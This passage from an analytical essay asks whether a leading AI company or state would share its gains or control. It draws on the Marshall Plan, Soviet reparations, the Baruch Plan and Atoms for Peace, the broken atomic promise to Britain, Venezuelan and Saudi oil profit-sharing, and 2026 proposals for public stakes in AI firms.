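Britain received the most Marshall Plan aid, $3.2 billion, followed by France with $2.7 billion, Italy with $1.5 billion, West Germany with $1.4 billion and the Netherlands with $1.1 billion. More than a fifth of the aid went to Italy and West Germany, which had been enemies a few years earlier. Sweden and Ireland, neutral in the war, also took part. *The Marshall Plan* (Crafts, 2011) puts the cost at a little over 1% of American output a year and the benefit at about 2% of the recipients' output.

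America allocated aid according to each country's shortage of dollars, not its poverty. In 1951 Truman moved $100 million of Marshall Plan funds to India, which had about 360 million people. That was less than 30 cents per person, compared with more than $100 per person in the Netherlands. Some Americans worried that the plan would help European countries hold on to their colonies. A small part of the money went to projects in the colonies, such as a bauxite mine in Jamaica, because the United States wanted the raw materials.

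Nearly all of the aid came as goods. A French importer, for example, paid francs for American machinery, the United States paid the American seller in dollars, and the francs went into a *counterpart fund*, which the French government could spend only on purposes American administrators approved. Each country also signed a treaty promising to steady its currency, raise production and lower trade barriers, including those against West Germany.

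Congress also protected American interests in the Marshall Plan. It required half the goods to travel on American ships and a quarter of the wheat to arrive as flour, which gave the milling work to American mills. Recipients spent about 70% of the aid dollars in the United States.

The conditions had less force than this suggests, because the countries that America was most afraid of losing could take the money and ignore a fair amount of the advice. The administrators did hold back aid from Greece in April 1950 and threatened to do the same to Italy. But Crafts explains that the United States badly wanted moderate governments to survive in France and Italy, so it had to release their counterpart funds whatever those governments did. It also made no serious attempt to stop Britain nationalising its industries, because it needed Britain as an ally.

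### An offer that Moscow was likely to refuse

Marshall had not excluded the Soviet Union, and his definition of Europe included everything west of Asia. Britain and France invited the Soviets to an early round of talks.

A week before Marshall's speech, senior State Department staff discussed a plan with William Clayton, the official in charge of economic affairs. The department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe* records their general agreement that Eastern European countries could join if they gave up the "near-exclusive Soviet orientation" of their economies. Clayton thought the plan would work without them. Western Europe needed their coal and grain, but he expected them to sell those anyway because they needed Western goods.

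In June, Clayton told Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, that the Russian position would have to change radically before Americans would approve of financing Russia, according to a record from George Washington University. He also suggested that the Soviet Union had little reason to take part in the first phase because it was not short of food or fuel.

The Soviet Union refused and pressed its satellites to do the same. It objected to disclosing its economic plans to other countries and said the Americans only wanted to sell more exports. Crafts thinks Congress would presumably have rejected the plan if the Soviets had accepted, and he cites an analysis by the economist Roy Gardner in which Washington could rationally expect the Soviets to refuse.

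Offering Marshall Plan aid to the Soviet Union cost the United States nothing and put the blame for dividing Europe on Moscow. An AI leader could do the same by offering its rivals a share of the benefits on terms they could not accept. Outsiders should therefore look at the conditions before counting such an offer as generous.

### Fear, trade and sympathy

Officials gave many reasons for the Marshall Plan. The economist Alec Cairncross, in *Marshall Plan*, finds a mixture of political and economic considerations behind it. The mixture matters here because only some of these motives could survive without a rival.

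Fear of communism is the best documented motive. Communist parties were already large in France and Italy, and American officials thought hungry voters might replace friendly governments with communist ones, which money might plausibly prevent. They did not expect the Red Army to invade. In November 1947 the State Department's planning staff, under the diplomat George Kennan, wrote in *Résumé of World Situation* that many people vastly exaggerated the danger of war. The staff credited the prospect of American aid, among other things, with halting the communists' political advance in Western Europe.

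Aid also looked cheap compared with expanding the army. In testimony held by the George C. Marshall Foundation (2014), Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, told senators that without such an effort the army and its budget should grow immediately.

The trade motive was real but harder to make sense of. Clayton warned his colleagues in May 1947 that a European collapse would cut American exports, leave goods unsold and bring on a depression. But paying customers to buy from you is usually bad business. A country that gives away $100 and gets $70 back in orders has given away $70 worth of goods and $30 in cash. It comes out ahead only if the workers and machines would otherwise have stood idle, or if the customers later buy with their own money. American officials expected both, but they also financed European steel mills that would compete with American ones, which would be odd if exports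 were their main aim.

West Germany's recovery was partly a means to these other ends. Its neighbours needed German machinery, and buying it from Germany rather than the United States would save dollars. France resisted German recovery. Without the Soviet threat, the United States might have sided with France and kept Germany weak for longer, so the Cold War probably contributed to the recovery as well.

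Humanitarian concern is the hardest motive to measure, because Marshall's language about hunger also suited every other motive. The relief of 1945 to 1947 is better evidence of it than his speech, because America sent food to hungry people when the Cold War had barely started. But that concern alone did not produce gifts on the scale of the Marshall Plan.

Another explanation for the change is that Americans had learned more about Europe's condition. Marshall told his audience that recovery would take more time and effort than anyone had foreseen, and that the visible destruction was probably less serious than the disruption to Europe's economy. A government that wanted Europe to recover, and found that loans weren't working, might have switched to gifts even if it feared no one. This probably explains part of the redesign, but not why Congress paid for it.

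### How Truman won over Congress

Truman, a Democrat, had to ask a Republican Congress to fund the Marshall Plan in an election year, when voters wanted tax cuts and most members could easily have spent the money at home. Opponents called the plan "money down a rat hole" and calculated that it would cost every American $129. They pointed to teachers, disabled veterans and old people who might go without so that Europeans could have more.

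The administration responded with one of the largest campaigns for a bill in American history. Cabinet members toured the country giving speeches. A citizens' committee with more than 300 prominent members wrote articles, circulated petitions and lobbied Congress. More than 200 members of Congress went to see Europe for themselves. Marshall spent a great deal of time with Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

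Truman also set up committees to study whether the country could afford the Marshall Plan. The best known was the President's Committee on Foreign Aid, led by the commerce secretary, Averell Harriman. Vandenberg had suggested it, and the administration filled it with industrialists so that nobody could call the plan socialist. In *European Recovery and American Aid* (1947), the committee concluded that the plan would be good for American business.

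Officials tried every argument they had and, according to the Congressional Research Service, found the communist threat the most compelling. In January 1948 the State Department published captured papers on Hitler and Stalin's 1939 agreement to divide Europe.

Then, in February, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. The Senate approved the plan on 13 March by 69 votes to 17, and the House on 31 March by 329 to 74. Kennan's staff had predicted in November that the communists' setbacks in the West would force Moscow to tighten its grip on the East and probably to clamp down completely on Czechoslovakia. If they were right, the prospect of American aid helped to provoke the coup that then persuaded Congress to fund the plan.

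The Marshall Plan had support even before the Prague coup. Polls in December 1947 found that only 17% of those who had heard of the plan opposed it, and Congress voted $522 million that month to get France, Italy and Austria through the winter. Without the coup, the plan would probably have been smaller or the vote closer. But Crafts, citing the historian James Cronin, considers it inconceivable that Congress would have supported another big aid programme without the wider Cold War. No one can test that claim, but it fits with what Congress had been willing to do in 1945.

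The plan also changed when the threat changed. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the US government worried less about hungry voters and more about armies. In September it told the Europeans that a growing part of the aid would go to rearmament. It suspended aid to Britain that December and closed the plan's agency about six months early.

### Did the aid rebuild Europe?

Europe's output rose by about a third during the four years of the Marshall Plan, and industrial production was 55% higher at the end of 1951 than in 1947. Many people have credited the plan, but in 1984 the historian Alan Milward argued that it deserved rather little credit, because the aid was small and most of Europe was already recovering.

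Crafts shows the arithmetic behind this view. If countries had put all of their aid into investment, annual investment would have risen by 2% of output. Europe's machines, buildings and other capital were worth about twice its annual output, so the capital stock would have grown one percentage point faster each year. Economists usually assume that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, so growth would have been at most about 0.35 points a year higher. A statistical study by Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan found nearly the same figure, 0.3 points. Over four years, that adds little more than 1% to output, compared with total growth of about 33%.

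Bradford DeLong and Eichengreen accept that the Marshall Plan's direct effect was small. They tested the idea that American coal kept European factories running, and found that losing it would have reduced Europe's output by at most 3%. In their view, the plan mattered because it changed policy. France and Italy both had high inflation, which they could end only by cutting spending or raising taxes, and each political camp was waiting for another to accept the burden. Aid worth 2% of national output made it less painful to give in first. The plan also backed a payments system that let European countries trade with one another without dollars. Trade among them more than doubled between 1950 and 1958, and by one later estimate, economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s.

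We can't credit the plan with all of that 20%. Crafts notes that Europe had other routes to freer trade, and that Spain, which got no Marshall aid, eventually opened up to trade too. He concludes that the direct effects were modest and the indirect ones possibly larger. His reading of the figures seems right to me, though the large estimates all depend on guessing what European governments would have done without American pressure.

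The political benefits are just as disputed. Communist strength in Western Europe fell by almost a third between 1946 and 1951, and Kennan thought most of the psychological effect came before any supplies arrived. But the journalist Theodore White wrote in 1953 that the recovery had "yielded no love for America" and had hardly reduced communist loyalty among the poorest workers. A leader that shares its gains to win gratitude should expect less than it hopes for, even from a programme widely regarded as a triumph.

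### The victor that took reparations

The Soviet Union also won the war, and it treated the countries under its control very differently. Finland agreed to hand over ships, machinery and other goods worth $300 million at 1938 prices. Moscow later reduced the bill to $226.5 million, and the last trainload crossed the border in September 1952. In today's money, the reduced bill came to around $1,300 for each of Finland's four million people, while the Marshall Plan gave West Germany about $300 per person.

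Romania owed another $300 million. It also had to accept joint companies, called SovRoms, to which the Soviet side mostly contributed leftover German equipment at inflated prices. In East Germany the Soviets dismantled factories and shipped them home, then took part of what the remaining ones produced. American officials had expected some of this. In July 1945 Clayton wrote in *The Assistant Secretary of State (Clayton) to the Secretary of State* that earlier talks gave the Russians good reason to feel entitled to half of whatever goods the allies could get out of Germany.

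Nobody knows the full amount, because dismantled factories are hard to price. A widely used estimate by the economist Paul Marer is that about $14 billion flowed from Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union in the decade after the war, roughly what the United States gave to Western Europe.

Values may partly explain the contrast, but the Soviet Union had also lost more than 20 million people and much of its industry, so it had far less to give and far more to rebuild. Finland, Romania and Germany had all fought against it, and demanding payment from defeated enemies was normal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a rich Soviet Union would have done.

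The Soviet case shows that having a rival isn't enough to make a victor share. Moscow feared Washington at least as much as Washington feared Moscow, yet it responded by taking more from its neighbours, which it could do because it held Eastern Europe with troops and police. The United States was trying to keep the support of governments that had to win elections, and it could not easily have done that by stripping their factories. On this evidence, fear leads a leader to share when it needs others' willing support, but can lead it to plunder when force is enough.

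### An AI leader in America's place

An AI leader could afford a Marshall Plan more easily than Truman could, though money was never the main obstacle. The United States was already rich enough in 1945 to give what it gave in 1948, but it chose to make loans instead.

America came to share its gains after 1945 because it had a rival that could win over its friends, needed European allies for their ports, armies and industry, and wanted customers. An AI leader that made no pledge may lack all three reasons. It may have no such rival left, and may need only the few countries that supply its chips. A company that sells AI needs customers with money, but a state whose machines made nearly everything it wanted would lose little if foreigners stopped buying.

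Voters complicate the comparison. Many Americans supported the plan out of sympathy, but public decency does not fully explain why the country shared. Voters had at first wanted tax cuts, and Truman's officials used fear to persuade Congress. A company's founders wouldn't need to win such a vote. They could give to the world faster than Truman did, but if they didn't want to, there would be no Congress to lobby unless a government stepped in.

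The Marshall Plan was also meant to be temporary. American officials said from the start that the aid would shrink each year, and Marshall wanted "a cure rather than a mere palliative". Temporary aid was reasonable for Europe, which had skilled workers and a long industrial history and needed only a few years of help before it could support itself again. But people whose work AI had made worthless might need a share of the leader's gains for the rest of their lives.

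## Whether a leader gives up control, judged by the Baruch Plan

The Marshall Plan cost the United States money but took away little of its power. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, is a better test of whether a leader will share control. In June 1946 the American government offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place dangerous atomic work under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and historians still disagree about how serious the offer was.

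Nobody had made American leaders promise to give up their nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the Baruch Plan as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

### Four years or twenty

Officials' willingness to share depended partly on how long they expected America's atomic monopoly to last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share scientific information with every country and let an international organisation carry out inspections. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need 20 years. He thought that if atomic weapons were going to exist, America should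 have "the best, the biggest and the most".

Whether the leader should give up its monopoly can depend on how long the monopoly would last. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of monopoly is worth 10 to the leader, and that the arms race that follows will do it 100 in harm. If the monopoly would last four years, the leader can avoid the race by giving up something worth 40. It would have to give up 200 if the monopoly would last 20 years, so it does better to keep the monopoly and accept the race.

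The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But Groves had won the argument in Washington, largely because he controlled the secrets. His estimate relied on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and few people knew enough about that effort to question him. Truman had declared in October 1945 that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long. By early 1946 he believed America's would last, and Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this change directly to Groves.

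Other officials came to favour sharing for different reasons. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, changed his mind after finding that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations with the Soviets. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had wanted to demand political reform in the Soviet Union in exchange for atomic cooperation. In September 1945, just before he retired, he proposed a simpler bargain in which the Soviets would not build a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bombs it had.

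Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Stimson may have wanted a legacy and had little to lose by proposing something so ambitious. They recommend looking for idealism among officials who are about to leave office. The drawback is that someone else then has to carry out the policy.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, his deputy, to lead a committee on international control. Expert consultants wrote most of the committee's report. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

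The consultants thought that inspecting national atomic programmes would not be enough. The first steps in making nuclear fuel are the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs, so an inspector could watch a plant operate legally for years and still not know what its owner intended.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to own the world's uranium and thorium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The Authority would also research atomic weapons so that it could recognise new dangers. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the Authority supplied. If a country was caught running its own plant that could make bomb material, that would be a violation whatever the plant's purpose.

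The Authority would have spread its plants across several countries so that none would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. This would have been real power-sharing, because the United States could not have taken back a plant on foreign soil. The consultants estimated that a country that seized a plant would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a significant threat. Other countries could go to war with it during that year.

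The report relied on denaturing, which meant treating reactor fuel to make it hard to use in bombs. Groves and several scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical. Los Alamos National Laboratory also notes that the plan depended on U.S.-Soviet cooperation because it relied more on openness than on punishment.

The consultants did not want to specify the stages by which America would hand over control. They feared that a timetable full of precautions would make the plan look like an American scheme built on distrust. Acheson's committee insisted on including the stages. Bush argued that America was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. The final version put the transfer of American bombs at the end of the process and didn't say when America would stop making new ones.

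### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a rich financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He spoke to the 12-nation UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the text of Baruch's speech. He kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and proposed that no country be able to veto it. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such a penalty. Baruch feared that a country could seize a plant and build a bomb within 12 months, while the Council was still arguing.

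Removing the veto would probably have made little difference. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, which other countries could wage without the Council's permission. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

The order in which countries would give things up mattered more. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. America would hand over information and facilities in later stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Baruch said that before a country gave up any "winning weapons", "it must have more than words to reassure it".

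Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". America would learn Soviet secrets at the start and could then abandon the process and lose little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviets had only two cards to play, America's ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and Baruch was asking them to show both before America decided whether to continue the game.

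### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. The two governments' proposals and the earlier report differed on most of the important points:

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous atomic work | International authority owns it | International authority owns or manages it | Each country keeps its own |
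| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Penalties | Left open | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |
| Checking for violations | Mostly through ownership | Ownership and inspection | A committee under the Security Council, with the veto |

America was never likely to accept a plan that required it to disarm before inspections were in place. The Soviets also had reasons to fear Baruch's plan. Inspectors could find their atomic sites, and American bombers could then attack those sites. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice probably be American.

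Compromise on inspection was difficult because checks thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) reports that the Soviets would accept periodic visits to declared plants but offered almost no means of finding secret ones. Wu also criticises the Americans for focusing on what would make control effective and giving little thought to what the Soviets might accept.

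In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. Soviet documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that his government also worried about appearing to oppose inspection altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The proposal made the Soviet position easier to defend in public but kept the veto.

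In December 1946 ten of the commission's members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The US Department of Energy's history calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". Delegates continued to discuss international control until November 1949, by which time the Soviets had tested a bomb.

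### Was it a real offer?

The consultants almost certainly meant what they proposed. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants thought the plan could work and was the most realistic way to deal with the bomb. America's willingness to discuss giving up its most powerful weapon is also some evidence of restraint, since no other country could have forced it to.

Baruch's own commitment was weaker. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians conclude that he and his advisers didn't try harder for an agreement because they thought they had already offered as much as America safely could. They expected America to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades if the Soviets refused. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who takes the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

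Truman had been attracted to international control, but he lost interest as relations with the Soviets worsened. In July 1946 he told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. By then, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, his administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviets would take the blame.

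The offer was probably sincere when the consultants wrote it and became less so as it passed to people with the power to carry it out. At each step they added protection for the American lead. Even so, the order of the stages doesn't prove bad faith. Bush's worry about the Soviet army was reasonable, and a government that wanted to disarm might still have wanted to see inspections working first.

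The Soviet refusal doesn't settle the question either, because Stalin would probably have refused a better offer. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. About forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's. Since no treaty took effect, nobody found out whether the United States would have surrendered its bombs at the plan's last stage.

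### The promise to Britain

America had promised Britain, its close ally, a share of atomic technology before the bomb existed. Britain had started the first serious bomb programme, then moved its experts into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner.

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the secret Quebec Agreement, which provided for cooperation during the war. A year later they signed a second secret document, which promised full collaboration after the war. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, many American policymakers, including Truman, did not know what he had promised.

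Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, went to Washington that November to try to renew the arrangement. The Americans told him that the president could not provide active collaboration through an executive agreement, a deal made without Congress's approval, but they accepted the principle of "full and effective cooperation". When the British asked for practical help in April 1946, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. America would not help Britain build or operate atomic plants.

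According to Wu, the main justification for not keeping the promise to one country was that the UN Charter and the coming talks on sharing control internationally made it impossible to keep such a deal secret.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually known as the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to give Britain the help it thought America had promised. Its supporters and opponents had mostly argued about whether civilians or soldiers should control atomic energy at home, and most of them knew nothing about an agreement with Britain. Britain had restarted its own programme after Hiroshima, and it tested a bomb in October 1952.

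This case counts against the idea that an early pledge will succeed where later motives fail. The United States made its promise before anyone knew that the bomb would work, and broke it within a year of winning the war. By then Britain had also lost much of its bargaining power, because its scientists had already contributed their knowledge, much as Vernon's mining companies had already dug their mines.

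A public contract like the Windfall Clause would avoid some of these problems, since later leaders of the company that signed it would know about it and a court could enforce it. But a court can't order a company to do something that a new law forbids. A government that saw advanced AI as a military secret could ban exports of the technology, whatever the developer had promised. It would have less reason to stop a company from sending money abroad.

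### Sharing reactors after losing the monopoly

The United States became more generous with atomic technology after other countries had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, under which America shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

Atoms for Peace conceded much less than the Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed. America kept its weapons and had already tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1952. An international agency for atomic energy began work in 1957, but Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes it as much weaker than the authority discussed in 1946 and limited to "partial measures" against the spread of weapons.

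The timing makes sense because, once America had lost its monopoly, keeping civilian technology to itself did less to protect its lead, and the Soviet Union could offer its own technology to countries that America turned away. Atoms for Peace therefore gives no reason to expect the same generosity from an AI leader whose monopoly is secure. It also suggests that a leader may share the peaceful uses of a technology without ever sharing control of the dangerous ones.

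### Applying the plan to AI

People have revived both the 1946 plan and the 1953 programme as models for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Emery-Xu and colleagues revisit the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea of international control and argue that new technologies may need solutions on that scale. Another is "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the Windfall Clause report, proposed in 2024. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out.

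Chips for Peace asks the leader to give up less than Baruch's plan did, so a leader is more likely to agree to it. But it could leave countries outside the group permanently behind. The rules on nuclear weapons are commonly criticized for the same reason. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz discusses, conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other.

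Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If there is no such point, a leader would always lose something important by letting others catch up.

International control of AI would be harder in other ways. Uranium mines and nuclear tests are easier to detect than the training of an AI model. Truman's government owned the bomb, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI, so a president who wanted to hand over control might first have to take it from the companies. But governments may have less to fear from one another than they did in 1946. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers had more in common and knew more about each other than America and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

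Campaigners have drawn different lessons from the plan's failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends designing AI agreements that make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than putting a dangerous technology under a single monopoly. Both lessons fit the evidence, but later events support the second more, since governments eventually agreed to partial controls.

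The atomic monopoly was also less powerful than an AI leader's advantage might be. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted America to threaten to attack Soviet atomic sites unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the public was tired of war and that America lacked the means to be confident of success. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and didn't know where to aim them, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Europe. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would face none of these military limits.

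### Who has to move first

A leader has the most reason to give up a monopoly when it expects to lose it soon, but a rival that expects the same has good reason to wait. An agreement is therefore easiest when the leader thinks its lead will be short and the rival thinks it will be long. In 1946, however, Truman thought the American atomic monopoly would last, and Stalin thought he could catch up or compensate with a larger army.

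Better information would not necessarily have helped. If Truman had known that the monopoly would end in 1949, he would have had more reason to offer generous terms, but Stalin would have had even less reason to accept them. The rival has to gain something while it waits for the leader to give up control, such as safety from attack or a say over how the leader uses its technology. The victor Ikenberry describes offers this kind of protection, but Baruch's plan offered the Soviets very little of it in the early stages, when they would have been most exposed.

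The order of concessions also matters because some are harder to reverse than others. If the Soviets had revealed their uranium supplies and atomic sites, they could not have taken the information back. America could have stopped making bombs and started again a month later, or even destroyed its existing bombs and kept the factories and knowledge to replace them. By this reasoning the leader should move first, since it can make a visible concession and still recover if the other side cheats.

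America could have stopped making bombs while the talks continued. This would have answered a complaint in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, that the plan let America go on making them through most of the process. But a pause would have been a bigger sacrifice than it seems, because America had so few bombs. A military plan from January 1946 was based on a stockpile of 196, when the real number was about seven. Truman didn't know how small the stockpile was until 1947, so he was in a poor position to judge how much America would give up by pausing.

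A pause might have made America's offer more believable, but Stalin could have welcomed it and carried on with his own programme. An AI leader would face the same risk if it stopped training more powerful systems during negotiations. It could limit that risk by keeping its chips and engineers ready and setting a date to resume training unless its rivals let inspectors in.

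## Whether sharing protects a company, judged by oil concessions and AI equity offers

Governments can take a company's profits by passing a law, though no foreign government could have ended America's atomic monopoly that way. In the twentieth century, governments often took oil companies' profits this way. In the 1940s and 1950s, the biggest oil companies agreed to give half their profits to the countries where they drilled, though they had made no pledge to do so when they started. They agreed mainly to protect their concessions, the contracts that let them extract oil for decades, but by 1980 they had lost most of the valuable ones.

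American AI companies have recently begun offering the public a share too, though a much smaller one. Nobody knows yet whether these offers will protect the companies, so the oil concessions are better evidence of whether sharing works.

### Half the profits in Venezuela

Mexico took over its foreign oil companies in 1938, and the companies in Venezuela, one of the world's largest exporters, had reason to fear the same. In 1943 Venezuela passed a law that raised royalties and taxes, aiming to give the state about half of the industry's profits. In return, the companies got new 40-year concessions to replace their old titles, some of which were open to legal challenge. The US government also wanted a settlement, because it needed Venezuelan oil for the war.

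A new government came to power in 1945 and concluded that the companies were still keeping more than half of the profits. In November 1948 it introduced an extra tax on any company whose profits exceeded what the state received from it. The army overthrew the government later that month but kept the equal split.

Every company in Venezuela had to pay, so sharing put none of them at a disadvantage against local competitors. They could still lose sales to Middle Eastern oil, which was cheaper to produce. Venezuela sent officials to the Middle East to recommend the same terms, which would help the Arab governments and raise the cost of competing oil.

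### Who paid for the Saudi deal

Saudi Arabia got its equal split in December 1950 from Aramco, which was owned by four American oil firms. King Ibn Saud needed money and knew what Venezuela was getting. American officials wanted him to get the split because they worried about Soviet influence in the region.

The deal cost Aramco very little because of American tax law. A company could deduct a foreign royalty only from its taxable profit, but it could subtract a foreign income tax directly from the tax it owed in the United States. So Saudi Arabia introduced an income tax.

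Suppose that Aramco earned $100 before paying anyone, that the royalty was $20, and that the American tax rate was 50%. These numbers are invented to show how the credit worked:

| | Royalty only | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia receives | $20 | $50 |
| US Treasury receives | $40 | $10 |
| Aramco keeps | $40 | $40 |

With only a royalty, Aramco owed $40 of American tax on $80. Under the equal split, it could subtract the $30 it had paid in Saudi income tax from that $40. The Saudi government gained $30, all of it from the US Treasury.

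The real figures followed this pattern closely. Between 1950 and 1951, Aramco's payments to Saudi Arabia rose from about $66 million to about $110 million, while its American taxes fell from about $50 million to about $6 million. The United States was in effect sending aid to an ally without a vote in Congress.

Aramco's willingness to share is therefore poor evidence that companies will give up their own profits to protect themselves. An AI company can't expect the same help. A US company that deducts a donation at the current 21% corporate tax rate recovers at most 21 cents of each dollar. The government that wants a share of an AI company's profits is usually the company's own, so no other government has a reason to cover the cost.

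### From half to everything

The equal split did not last. Venezuela raised its taxes again in 1958, which took the state's share above 60%. Half the profits also did not satisfy governments that had no say over how large the profits would be. The companies still decided how much oil to pump and what price to post for it, and governments calculated their taxes from that price. When the companies cut the posted price in 1960 without the governments' consent, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq and Kuwait founded OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

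Host governments then took over the oil companies' operations. Iraq nationalised its main foreign oil company in 1972. Saudi Arabia acquired 25% of Aramco's operations in 1973, 60% in 1974 and the rest by 1980. Venezuela nationalised its industry on 1 January 1976, seven years before the 1943 concessions were due to expire. It paid about $1 billion in compensation, far less than the companies thought their property was worth.

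Sharing didn't prevent seizure, but it may have delayed it. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, majority-owned by the British government, resisted an equal split until early 1951, by which time the Saudis already had one with Aramco. Iran's parliament voted to nationalise Anglo-Iranian that March, while Aramco kept full ownership for another 22 years.

This is only one comparison, and Iranians had other grievances against a company owned by a foreign government. Much of the delay may also have been unrelated to sharing. In the 1950s a government that seized its oil could struggle to sell it, as Iran found when the major companies boycotted its exports. American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953. By the 1970s oil was scarcer, more of the producing countries had their own engineers, and Western governments were less able to intervene. The oil companies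 were in what Vernon called an obsolescing bargain, in which a company loses bargaining power once it has invested.

Even delaying seizure can be worth a great deal to a company. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, the first 25 years of a steady profit make up about 91% of the business's total value. A company that gives away half its profits and keeps the business for 25 years gets about 45% of that value. One that shares nothing gets about 38% if it loses everything after five years, and 49% if it loses everything after seven. Giving up half therefore pays only if seizure would otherwise come within about six years. Aramco's decision was much easier because the Treasury was paying for the profits it gave up.

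A deal that protects a company for only the next few years may be worth less to an AI company than to an oil company. An oil field produces for decades at a fairly predictable rate, but an AI company's profits could be many times larger in ten years than they are now. If most of the value lies far in the future, the deal doesn't protect very much of it.

### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, before any of the year's proposals in Congress to give the public a stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a plan to start the fund with shares donated by companies rather than with taxpayers' money. OpenAI had reportedly been discussing it with White House officials for over a year.

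Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wanted much more. On 1 June he proposed a national fund that would receive half of the companies' stock (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). He presented this as restitution, not a gift, and Hale (2026) takes the headline *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* from his argument. His complaint, as McNeal (2026) explains in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, is that companies trained AI on people's work and then kept the profits.

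President Trump took up the idea four days later. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI was prepared to donate shares, but Anthropic was "sitting it out". Later that month, Trump argued in an interview that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). An AI company could have the same political reason for sharing its gains.

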